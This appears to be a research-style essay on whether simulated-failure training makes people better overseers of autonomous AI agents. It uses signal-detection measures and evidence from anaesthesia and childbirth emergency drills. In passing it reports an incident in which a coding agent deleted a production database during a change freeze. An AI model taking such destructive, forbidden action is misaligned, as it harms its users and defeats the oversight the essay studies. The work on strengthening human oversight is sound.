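# Does simulated failure training make people better overseers of autonomous agents?

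## What overseers do and what training would have to change

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing and taking actions itself, such as editing files, running commands, sending emails or issuing refunds. An overseer is the person responsible for watching the agent as it works and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. Almost all of the agent's actions are sound, and the overseer has to catch the rare one that isn't, such as a command that wipes a customer database during an afternoon of harmless edits.

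People can be very poor at catching an agent's dangerous commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or rejected an agent's commands. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers also had no data of their own at risk, so developers guarding a real project might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

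Anaesthetists, pilots and chemical plant operators have long had to prepare for failures they seldom meet. They rehearse with simulated failures, which instructors stage in a simulator or in live work. Afterwards there is often a debriefing, a guided discussion of what happened and why. Overseers could be trained in a similar way through failure exposure, in which trainees experience an actual failure of the automation instead of only being warned that it might fail. An organisation could also use planted failures, which it inserts into real work without announcing them. It is not obvious that either method would help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of measures such as training overseers as apparently inconsistent.

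### The steps of oversight

Someone has to watch the agent while it runs. Reviewing the finished output misses errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. For training, it helps to divide the work slightly differently. The overseer must notice a cue, interpret it, decide whether to act, intervene in time, and then repair whatever the agent has damaged. Practice might help with some of these steps more than others.

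Even a skilled overseer can miss a problem because the cue never appears on the screen. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate whether information is available from whether a person detects it. If an agent's log reads "cleaned up old records" without listing which records, rehearsal will not help the person reading it. When the cue is visible, training can teach people where to look.

Interpretation is harder, and an experiment with a coding agent suggests where people go wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 usable cases, but in only 40 did they examine a risk that the task's requirements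 raised. The result exposed the defect in 35 of those 40 cases, participants understood what the result meant in 30, and they fixed the defect in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

The largest loss therefore came when people chose what to check, before they had any evidence that could reveal a fault. In one task, the agent's code totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but the overseer has to think of that test.

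Practice may help. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. The clearest gain was in recognising defects, which rose from 31% of cases to 54%, although participants did not check more often. Every participant got the same feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of growing familiarity with the tasks or suspicion that they contained traps. One participant mentioned this suspicion in an interview.

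The overseer then decides whether to object. This is the step that training can most easily change without improving anything. For example, a frightening course may make people more likely to object to everything.

To intervene, an overseer needs authority, a working control and the skill to use it before the damage spreads. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified incidents with deployed agents. They ended up separating cases with no timely intervention from cases where an intervention or handover failed, because the person could have done different things in each. In one incident they describe, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. Drills could teach overseers to find the stop control quickly and to know what state a half-finished job will be in when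 they stop it, but adding a missing control is up to whoever builds the system.

Recovery looks trainable too, since restoring a backup or revoking a credential is a procedure. It also matters because most agent actions can apparently be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify almost a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, that analysis looked at actions one at a time, and a long chain of reversible actions may still be very hard to undo.

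In the same study, newer users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. If so, training people only to approve or reject single commands would prepare them for a task that many of them will soon stop doing.

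### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. Someone who has approved fifty sound commands and approves the next without reading it is complacent if one command in a thousand can destroy a database. Checking less is reasonable when the agent is reliable and its mistakes do little harm, and a person who read every line of every harmless edit would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

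Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking and judgement. In a discussion of biased hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who call it "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the agent reports that all tests pass, and the overseer never opens the code to find that it doesn't handle refunds. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation or approving a wrong action, such as when the agent proposes deleting a "redundant" table that the billing system still uses and the overseer clicks yes.

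In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the best-known review of these effects, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, they wrote, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If that is true of every kind of training, simulated failures will not help. But simple practice mostly means more hours with automation that works, which might teach people that checking is a waste of time. Practice in which the automation fails is a different experience, so its effects need separate evidence.

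### Transfer, and the four levels at which people judge training

Transfer means applying what one learned in training to real work. It depends partly on fidelity, or how closely the simulation matches the real thing. Physical fidelity concerns appearance, and functional fidelity concerns decisions and cues. A flight simulator needs an expensive replica of a cockpit, but an agent's overseer works at a screen, which is cheap to copy. The difficulty is therefore mostly in reproducing the decisions and cues.

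One part of that difficulty is prevalence, the share of cases in which something is wrong. A two-hour exercise with one failure would teach little, so a designer will want to include several. The trainee then learns to find failures when they are more common and more expected than they will be on the job.

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American academic who studied workplace training, began to set out four levels of evaluation that trainers still use. The first is reaction, which is whether trainees liked the course and thought it useful. The second is learning, which is what they know or can do when it ends, usually measured by a test in the classroom or simulator. The third is behaviour, which is what they do differently back at work. The fourth is outcomes, which for an overseer would mean fewer or less severe harms from the agent.

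Success at one level doesn't establish success at the next, for different reasons at each level. Trainees can enjoy a course and leave confident without having learned to detect anything. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants missed the defect in 43 cases and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them. A questionnaire about how prepared people feel is therefore weak evidence of how prepared they are.

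A change of setting and the passage of time can both keep what overseers learn in training from affecting their behaviour. The same experiment included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the supplied checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. But if the alertness that follows a failure does fade after a single success, overseers would have little of it left six months after training, and any lasting benefit would have to come from knowledge or habit.

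Overseers can behave better without improving outcomes. They may spot a bad action but stop it too late, or stop so many good actions that the losses cancel the gain. A team may also go a year without an accident because its agent happened to do nothing dangerous. Because serious failures are rare, outcomes alone seldom show whether a course worked, so it is very important to measure behaviour properly.

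### Telling failures from sound actions

An overseer's performance is measured with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures that the person stops. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound actions that the person stops, which are called false stops. False stops do harm too. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well AI supervisors oversee other agents, includes a warning in the supervisor's instructions that intervening on an agent that was going to succeed can break its work.

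A high hit rate by itself proves nothing, since anyone can reach 100% by stopping everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a theory that psychologists developed for people picking out faint signals from noise. Each action gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. Sound actions mostly give weak impressions and harmful ones stronger impressions, but the two overlap, and the overseer objects whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and the criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. In the notation of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), with F for the false alarm rate:

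d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person stops harmful and sound actions at the same rate, and so does no better than chance at telling them apart. A positive c means that the person needs a lot of evidence before objecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, explains that a negative c means that the person tends to reject actions.

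Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Before training, an overseer has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. After training, the rates are 80% and 15%. The last column below shows an overseer whose hit rate also rises to 80% but whose false alarm rate stays at 5%.

| | Before training | After training | Same catches, no extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
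| False alarm rate | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| False stops, of 9,990 sound actions | about 500 | about 1,500 | about 500 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.49 |
| Criterion, c | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

This course hardly changed d′, which measures how well the person tells good actions from bad. The person caught a third more bad actions because they had become more suspicious. Reporting only that increase would be accurate but misleading, since a memo telling staff to object more often might have had the same effect.

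The two extra catches could still be worth the roughly 1,000 extra false stops that come with them, if letting a harmful action through is more than about 500 times as bad as stopping a sound one. That may be true of a deleted database, but surely not of a badly worded email. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Under that rule, over-reliance means using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one that is too strict.

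Complacency can also lower d′. If the overseer in the first column approved every second action without reading it, both rates would halve, to 30% and 2.5%, and d′ would drop from 1.9 to about 1.4, even though they judged the actions they did read as well as before. Training that got them to read every action again would raise measured sensitivity without teaching them anything new about agents.

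The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but how well they told dangerous commands from sound ones also depends on their false alarm rate, which Anthropic does not give. In ordinary use of its coding agent, people reject about 3% of requests to approve commands, and most of those requests are probably harmless. If the testers rejected sound commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, but if they rejected 13.6% of sound commands, it was zero. The hit rate alone also can't show whether its decline from 17% to 5% over a session came from worse discrimination or from a growing reluctance to object.

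## Anaesthesia and cardiac arrest: from the simulator to the patient

An anaesthetist spends much of an operation watching the monitors of a stable patient. Occasionally the patient suddenly deteriorates, and the anaesthetist has a few minutes to find the cause and treat it. Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding are fairly common across a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, according to a summary of Arriaga, Bader and Wong (2013), *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*. Autonomous agents may well produce a similar pattern, in which a company has an incident every month but most of its overseers have never seen one.

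### One session, step by step

The trainee walks into a mock operating theatre where a life-sized mannequin lies on the table. A good mannequin breathes and has a pulse, heart sounds and reactive pupils. Monitors beside it show its oxygen level, heart rhythm and blood pressure. An operator out of sight changes these signs according to a script.

Suppose the script is a severe allergic reaction to a drug. The blood pressure drops, the heart speeds up and the oxygen level starts to fall. Bleeding could explain the first two signs, so the trainee has to look for more evidence while keeping the patient alive. The script has the signs recover if the trainee gives adrenaline and get worse if the trainee keeps treating the wrong problem.

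Other people in the room, some of them also trainees, play the surgeon and the nurses. Instructors rotate the trainees so that each learns what the other jobs involve. *Impact and Implementation of Simulation-Based Training for Safety* (Bilotta, Werner and colleagues, 2013) describes scenarios that last 25 to 40 minutes and that instructors film.

Konia and Yao (2013), in *Simulation*, divide the debriefing that follows into three phases. The group first recalls what happened and what each person did, then talks about how it felt, and finally analyses the case and works out what to do differently with a real patient. The second phase is useful because people who have just been in charge of a dying patient, even a simulated one, can find it hard to switch straight to analysis.

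This format comes largely from the American anaesthetist David Gaba and colleagues, whose programme is called anaesthesia crisis resource management. They adapted it from crew resource management, the training in decision-making and teamwork that airlines give to flight crews. Bilotta and colleagues date its beginnings in anaesthesia to the 1980s. The programme concentrates on what doctors call nontechnical skills, such as communicating and sharing out work, because a team can know the right treatment and still fail to deliver it. Ordinary apprenticeship teaches these skills badly because emergencies are unpredictable and students mostly watch when one happens.

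### Two studies with real patients

During many heart operations, a bypass machine does the work of the heart and lungs. Returning that work to the patient's body at the end is called weaning, and it can go badly wrong. Bruppacher (2010), in *Simulation-based training improves physicians' performance in patient care in high-stakes clinical setting*, compared two ways of teaching weaning to senior anaesthesia trainees. Some trained on a simulator, while others attended interactive seminars. Assessors then scored the trainees as they weaned real patients.

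The simulator group scored 89.9% and the seminar group 75.4%, according to Bilotta and colleagues. Five weeks after training, the scores were 93.2% and 77%. The simulator group also scored higher on nontechnical skills, at 14.1 points against 11.7.

Bruppacher's trial is unusually good evidence. Konia and Yao cite a review of 320 papers on simulation in anaesthesia, of which only 11 examined patient outcomes. Just two of those, including this one, were randomised trials whose assessors did not know how each doctor had trained. Random assignment matters because keen doctors tend to volunteer for simulator courses and might have done better anyway. The comparison group also got some teaching, so the trial didn't just show that teaching is better than no teaching.

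The trial was small, though, and its scores measured the trainees' performance, not patient outcomes. Weaning is also scheduled, so everyone in the theatre knows when it is about to happen. The trial therefore shows that simulation can teach a difficult procedure, but not that it helps anyone notice an unexpected failure.

Cardiac arrests do come without warning. In 2008 Diane Wayne and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago published a study of how teams had handled real arrests in the university's hospital. *Progress Toward Improving the Quality of Cardiac Arrest Medical Team Responses*, a 2011 follow-up by Didwania, McGaghie and colleagues, summarises the study. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, led the teams. The second-year residents had practised on a simulator for eight hours, with feedback, and the third-year residents had not.

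The researchers used hospital records from 2004 to check whether the team at each arrest began with basic life support, gave the right first drug and dose, gave the right later drugs, and used electric shocks or pacing properly. Teams with a simulator-trained leader followed the guidelines 68% of the time, compared with 44% for the others.

Self-selection can't explain this gap, because every second-year resident took the course. The third-years also had an extra year of experience and had recently retaken the standard life-support course, so if anything they should have done better. But the study was not randomised, covered a single hospital, and relied on notes made during emergencies. Patients in the two groups survived at similar rates despite the better care.

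Didwania and colleagues then looked at the first half of 2008, when all the leaders had trained on the simulator. Residents who had trained within the previous six months scored 86%, and those who had trained 12 to 18 months earlier scored 88%. The researchers concluded that the skill had lasted. That would be encouraging, because other studies have found that emergency skills fade without practice.

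I would be cautious about that conclusion.

The scores of recently trained residents rose from 68% in 2004 to 86% in 2008, even though the hospital had cut the course from eight hours to six. Didwania and colleagues suggest that simpler guidelines, issued in 2005, may have helped. Something other than the course seems to have raised scores by 18 points, not much less than the 24-point gap between trained and untrained leaders in 2004. There was no untrained group in 2008, so nobody knows how well untrained residents would have done by then.

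The job itself provides little practice. In the same records, 48 of the 78 residents led no arrests in the six months.

In both studies, measurement starts after someone has recognised the problem, since an arrest team arrives only once somebody has raised the alarm. The results are therefore mainly evidence about the later steps of oversight (intervening and repairing the damage) and much less about noticing a cue. Neither study could measure a false alarm rate, because every case was real.

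### From test scores to patients

The largest review of the evidence is *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011), which combined 609 studies with 35,226 trainees. Each study compared simulation with no training, or compared the same people before and after simulation training. The review reports each result as an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With an effect size of 0.5, the average trained person does better than about 69% of untrained people.

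The table gives their pooled effect sizes, with the number of studies in brackets. "Skills" means performance in a test setting, and "behaviour" means performance with real patients.

| What the studies measured | All studies | Randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 (118) | 0.63 (16) |
| Skills: time taken | 1.14 (210) | 0.75 (47) |
| Skills: how well people worked | 1.09 (426) | 0.98 (87) |
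| Skills: quality of the result | 1.18 (54) | 0.76 (15) |
| Behaviour: time taken | 0.79 (20) | 1.01 (13) |
| Behaviour: other measures | 0.81 (50) | 0.85 (30) |
| Effects on patients | 0.50 (32) | 0.37 (14) |

In the randomised trials, the effects on behaviour are about as large as the effects on skills, and the clear drop comes only with patients. The first column shows a steadier decline from the classroom to the patient, but part of its drop between skills and behaviour may come from weak studies that overstate how much people learn. Two-thirds of the 609 studies had no comparison group and only tested the same people before and after training.

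Each row of the table comes from different studies, so the table doesn't follow one group of trainees from the test to the ward. Researchers who take the trouble to measure real care may also run better courses. Even so, a smaller effect on patients is to be expected, because a patient's recovery depends on many things besides the doctor's skill. An effect size of 0.37 is still worth having, since it would put the average patient-related result after training ahead of about 64% of results without it.

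About 89% of the studies measured only knowledge or skills, and the skills tests usually used the simulator that the trainees had practised on. Only 109 of 690 skill measurements used a different kind of simulation. Cook and colleagues doubted that the field needed more comparisons of simulation with no intervention, and asked for studies of when and how to use simulation.

A later meta-analysis, *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (2023), used a stricter comparison. It covers 59 randomised trials that compared simulation with ordinary teaching on the same topic and held the final test outside the training simulator. The overall effect size was 0.80. For knowledge it was 0.55, less than half of Cook and colleagues' figure, which suggests that lectures teach facts fairly well and that simulation is more useful for practising how to apply them.

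Two of its other results matter for planning courses for working professionals. Training spread over more than one day had an effect size of 0.94, compared with 0.58 for a single day. For doctors already in practice the estimate was 0.64, but the margin of error ran from −0.16 to 1.44, so the training may not have helped them. All the tests took place immediately after training.

Recent work has not filled the gap. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 sources from 2019 to 2025. It finds that simulation improves knowledge, skills, teamwork and the process of care, but describes the evidence that emergency team training saves lives as only suggestive. It also lists long-term retention as an open question, and no follow-up in its summary of training for individual clinicians lasts longer than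 three months.

Evidence is especially thin for the team training that Gaba's programme inspired. *Simulation-based team training in time-critical clinical presentations* (Weile, Nebsbjerg and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 13 studies of training for emergencies other than cardiac arrest and major injury. None was randomised, two measured behaviour at work, and none measured patient outcomes. In one study, 14 emergency doctors rated a crisis management course very highly, but their performance in simulated crises showed no statistically significant improvement. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real effect, but the doctors' high ratings are not evidence of one.

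Studies of real emergencies are also limited by small numbers. Many hospitals run mock codes, which are scheduled or unannounced rehearsals of a cardiac arrest on the ward. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* reports that staff at a children's hospital started resuscitation sooner after such a programme began. It compared 13 patients before with 19 after, too few to distinguish anything but a very large change in survival from chance. Ismail and Kattan (2026), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Mock Code Simulations on Code Blue Outcomes*, still describe evidence on real arrests as scarce in hospitals like theirs, a large Saudi centre for adults. Their study compares records from before and after a programme, so its results could reflect background improvement like that seen at Northwestern. Childbirth emergencies are more frequent, and researchers have been able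 to compare outcomes for many more patients.

### How much of the benefit comes from debriefing?

People who teach with simulators tend to think that most of the learning happens in the debriefing. Bilotta and colleagues call it the most important factor in learning and retention. Konia and Yao repeat a saying that the reason to run a simulation is to debrief it. They cite an experiment by Georges Savoldelli and colleagues in which trainees' nontechnical skills did not improve after a simulated crisis without a debriefing, but improved if they received spoken feedback.

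Elaborate equipment may add little. ICE Blog (2013), a medical education blog, describes a randomised trial that compared spoken debriefing with and without video. Both groups improved from the first scenario to the second, and their scores did not differ, though the blogger noted that the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

Staff can debrief real emergencies as well. Edelson (2008) studied weekly sessions in which residents reviewed their resuscitations, using data from a defibrillator that had recorded the quality of their chest compressions. Resuscitation quality was better, and more patients' hearts started beating again, when residents had both these sessions and the defibrillator's live feedback than in an earlier group that had only the live feedback. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, but the method would be easy to copy for overseers, since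 logs usually record what an agent did and when.

The pooled studies give less support to debriefing. Cook and colleagues found that courses with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects, though they had expected the opposite. The 2023 meta-analysis likewise found larger effects where teachers gave no instruction during the simulation. Neither result shows that feedback is useless, because courses differ in many ways at once and teachers may give more feedback on harder material. Experiments like Savoldelli's, which change only the debriefing, are better evidence, but there are few of them.

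### Does more realism mean more transfer?

Expensive mannequins make sense if people perform better with patients after training on a realistic simulator. Grierson, Norman and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-based education and the challenge of transfer*, describe the belief that they do as a corollary of an assumption educators seldom state, that skills transfer easily from the simulator to the clinic.

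Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) tested the belief by collecting 24 studies that compared high-fidelity with low-fidelity simulation. The studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as managing a cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulation worked better than no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for high fidelity, and the average differences were 1% to 2%.

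A non-significant result in a small study means little on its own, but average differences that small across several kinds of task are harder to dismiss. The 2023 meta-analysis points slightly the other way, with an effect size of 0.90 for realistic mannequins and simulation centres and 0.70 for virtual reality, but the margins of error overlap heavily. Both technologies are also expensive, and the analysis excluded cheap simulators, so it doesn't show whether they would have done as well.

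One explanation is that "high fidelity" often describes physical resemblance, which matters less than function. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (2014) recommends dropping the word "fidelity" and paying less attention to physical resemblance than to functional task alignment, which is close to functional fidelity. A rubber tube looks nothing like a blood vessel, but it can be a good model of one for someone learning to stitch. Xu and colleagues also put function ahead of appearance.

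Even expensive mannequins can differ from patients in details that matter. Bilotta and colleagues describe a study that used scans to measure the space at the back of the throat, which affects how hard it is to insert a breathing tube. The space averaged 13.5 cubic centimetres in patients and between 30.6 and 68.5 in the mannequins. A doctor who learned only on the roomiest mannequin would have practised an easier task than the real one, though Bilotta and colleagues add that an easier task might suit a beginner.

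*Thrive or overload?* describes an experiment in which novices practised either a simple or a complex version of lumbar puncture (inserting a needle into the lower back). The simple group performed better during training and in a later test. When they moved to a more complex task, their performance fell, while the other group's held steady. The two groups ended up about equal overall, although the simple group breached sterility less often. Starting with clear cases therefore seems reasonable, but if a course ends there, its results will probably overstate how well trainees cope with messier ones.

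The medical evidence gives some reason to train an agent's overseer with realistic log entries, including ambiguous ones, and to let the trainee investigate and stop the agent as they would at work. It gives little reason to spend much on copying the company's logos and menus.

### Checklists as an alternative to training

Some failures in a crisis happen because people forget steps they know well. Arriaga and colleagues tested whether crisis checklists would help by putting 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. Each team managed half of its crises with the checklists and half from memory.

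The teams included anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with someone playing the surgeon, and spent six hours in the simulator. *Checklist improves crisis management* lists emergencies including severe allergic reactions, massive bleeding and air bubbles in the bloodstream. *Surgical checklists improve safety in OR crises*, from Becker's ASC, reports that teams working from memory missed 23% of the critical steps, compared with 6% for teams with checklists.

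Because each team worked both with and without the checklists, differences in skill between teams can't easily explain the result. But the experiment took place entirely in a simulator, so it doesn't show that the checklists help real patients. The participants also knew they were there to manage crises. On an ordinary day, someone first has to recognise the crisis and pick the right checklist, and having the checklists available doesn't help with either.

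Course designers should still take the size of the effect seriously. If an overseer's main difficulty is remembering how to revoke an agent's credentials or restore a backup, a one-page list beside the stop button may help more than an afternoon of training, and unlike training, it won't be forgotten. But people have to use it properly, and Bilotta and colleagues warn that staff sometimes skip steps on a checklist or tick them off before doing them.

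## Childbirth emergency drills: the same training with different results

In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have a few minutes to free the baby before it runs dangerously short of oxygen. The natural reaction is to pull harder on the head, which can damage the brachial plexus, the network of nerves that controls the arm. Many injured babies recover, but some never gain full use of the arm.

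*Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* describes drills at an American hospital in which staff learn instead to call for help, bring the mother's thighs up against her belly (the McRoberts manoeuvre) and press just above her pubic bone. They can also turn the baby's shoulders or deliver the arm that lies further back. No single order suits every case, according to *Posterior arm delivery versus the shoulder shrug maneuver in shoulder dystocia management*, so staff have to judge what to try next.

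Shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck after the head is out, is a good test of simulated failures. It is rare, occurring in 0.2% to 2.1% of vaginal births according to GLOWM's *Shoulder Dystocia*, a chapter in an online medical textbook. It comes without warning, staff can practise the response, and hospitals can count the injuries. As with cardiac arrests, though, the studies are mostly about how staff respond to the problem rather than whether they notice it, because it is hard to miss.

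### Twelve years in Bristol

In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, started a one-day emergency course that midwives and doctors took together. They spent thirty minutes of it practising for shoulder dystocia. The course grew into PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training), which hospitals in several countries now use.

Tim Draycott and colleagues published a before-and-after comparison in 2008. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* reports their main result, that injuries fell from 9.3% to 2.3% of shoulder dystocia cases. The relative risk was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.11 to 0.57.

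*Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2016), a follow-up by Joanna Crofts and colleagues, added a third period. It puts the rate before training at 7.4%, lower than the earlier figure, perhaps because that figure included other injuries, such as broken bones. The last row of this table is calculated from the number of births in each period, which Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) give in *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*.

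| | Before training, 1996–99 | After, 2001–04 | After, 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 15,908 | 13,117 | 17,073 |
| Shoulder dystocia cases | 324 (2.0%) | 262 (2.0%) | 562 (3.3%) |
| Cases where staff used a recognised manoeuvre | 46% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Brachial plexus injuries | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| Injuries per 100 cases | 7.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Injuries per 1,000 births | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At the pre-training rate per birth, the hospital would have had about 20 injuries in the first period after training and 26 in the second. It had 6 and 7, and none of the 7 lasted more than a year. Papageorgiou and colleagues report higher counts for the same periods (39 before training, then 10 and 8), but these also fell sharply.

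Between the second and third periods, injuries per case fell by almost half, but injuries per birth hardly changed. Staff were diagnosing shoulder dystocia more often, so similar numbers of injuries were spread over more cases. The fall between the first and second periods is more convincing, because the share of births with a diagnosis stayed at 2.0%. Bristol seems to have made nearly all of its progress in the first few years and then kept it.

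### Hospitals where injuries did not fall

*Management of shoulder dystocia* (2007) covers 79,781 vaginal births in one maternity unit from 1991 to 2005. Staff used the McRoberts manoeuvre in 3% of shoulder dystocia cases in the first five years and in 91% in the last five. Over the 15 years, shoulder dystocia, brachial plexus injuries and oxygen deprivation all became more common.

That study followed the spread of a manoeuvre and did not evaluate a course, so it isn't an example of drills failing. But it weakens one argument for the Bristol course, that injuries must have fallen because staff used the right manoeuvres more often. A team can carry out the recommended first step and still pull too hard afterwards.

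Another hospital did train its staff specifically in shoulder dystocia. Brachial plexus injuries affected 54 babies (1.5 per 1,000 births) in 1994–98 and 72 (1.7 per 1,000) in 2004–08. The difference could easily be chance. However, the hospital's caesarean rate had risen from 10.7% to 18.4%, which should have prevented some injuries even without training. The two periods were also a decade apart, so the injury rate might have risen further without training. As in Bristol, there was no untrained comparison group.

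### What a before-and-after comparison can hide

Training itself can change the number of diagnosed cases. According to GLOWM, most authors define shoulder dystocia as a birth that needs manoeuvres beyond gentle pulling on the head. A midwife who has just been on a course may use a manoeuvre early, when a little patience would have been enough, and the birth then counts as a case.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 births, 100 diagnosed cases and 10 injuries, so that 10% of cases end in injury. After a course, staff also record 60 mild cases they would have ignored before. If there are still 10 injuries, the rate per case drops to about 6%, although no baby is better off.

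Wagner, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions to decrease complications after shoulder dystocia*, found signs of this across 16 before-and-after studies with 428,552 births. Injuries fell from 12.1% to 5.7% of shoulder dystocia cases, a relative risk of 0.37 (interval 0.26 to 0.57), but diagnoses rose from 1.2% to 1.7% of vaginal births. Measured against all births, the relative risk of injury was 0.53 (interval 0.21 to 1.26). They estimated a 94% probability that injuries fell, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Caesareans probably also became more common, which would account for some of the reduction.

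In a study from Helsinki, the size of the improvement depends on the denominator. *Impact of simulation training on the management of shoulder dystocia* compares 2010–14 with the years after regular drills began in 2015. MDedge (2022), a medical news service, reports that permanent injuries fell from 43.5% to 6.0% of shoulder dystocia cases, and from 0.05% to 0.02% of all births. The second drop is smaller, but it is better evidence and still a large improvement.

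A company that trains overseers could make the same mistake. If people report more incidents after a course, the average reported incident will probably be less serious, even if the agents do as much damage as before. Harm per thousand agent tasks would be a safer measure.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Rare injuries vary a lot from year to year, and hospitals tend to start training after a bad year, so the next year will usually be better whatever they do. *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Texas that began because newborn specialists noticed a rise in injuries during 2023. Afterwards, injuries linked to shoulder dystocia fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of births. The comparison covered only ten months before and ten months after the training, and the difference was not statistically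 significant (p = 0.097). The drills may have helped, or the injury rate may just have returned to normal.

Bristol's lasting low rate doesn't rule out this explanation, since a hospital that returns to normal should stay there. Its starting rate is more useful evidence, and that apparently wasn't unusually high. *Posterior arm delivery versus the shoulder shrug maneuver in shoulder dystocia management* gives a usual range of 0.5 to 3 brachial plexus injuries per 1,000 births. Bristol's rate fell from 1.5, well inside that range, to slightly below it.

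Injuries may also have been falling everywhere. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Epidemiology of Brachial Plexus Birth Palsy* describes a dramatic decline across the United States between 1997 and 2012, so an American hospital that started drills in those years would probably have seen some improvement anyway. The patients can also change. In *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury*, injuries fell from 30% to about 11% of cases after training, but the mothers' body mass index and the babies' weight had also fallen. The link with training remained after statistical adjustment for such differences, but adjustment can only account for what the researchers measured.

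Some before-and-after studies are too small to rule out chance. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury* reports that injuries at Hannover Medical School fell from 7 in 48 cases to 1 in 23, a difference well within the range of chance. Asphyxia (a dangerous lack of oxygen) rose from 3 cases in 48 to 4 in 23. Papageorgiou and colleagues, most of whom work at Hannover, nevertheless say that their hospital's data showed "substantially reduced adverse outcomes". Their review of PROMPT, in which 37 of 42 studies reported improvements, deserves some caution for the same reason.

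### Two randomised trials

Trained and untrained staff attend the same births, so both large trials randomised whole maternity units rather than individual staff.

*Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, 2017) reports the Dutch trial, known as TOSTI. Staff from 12 obstetric units took a one-day course at a simulation centre, while staff from another 12 units got no such training. The course was based on crew resource management, which anaesthetists had borrowed from airlines.

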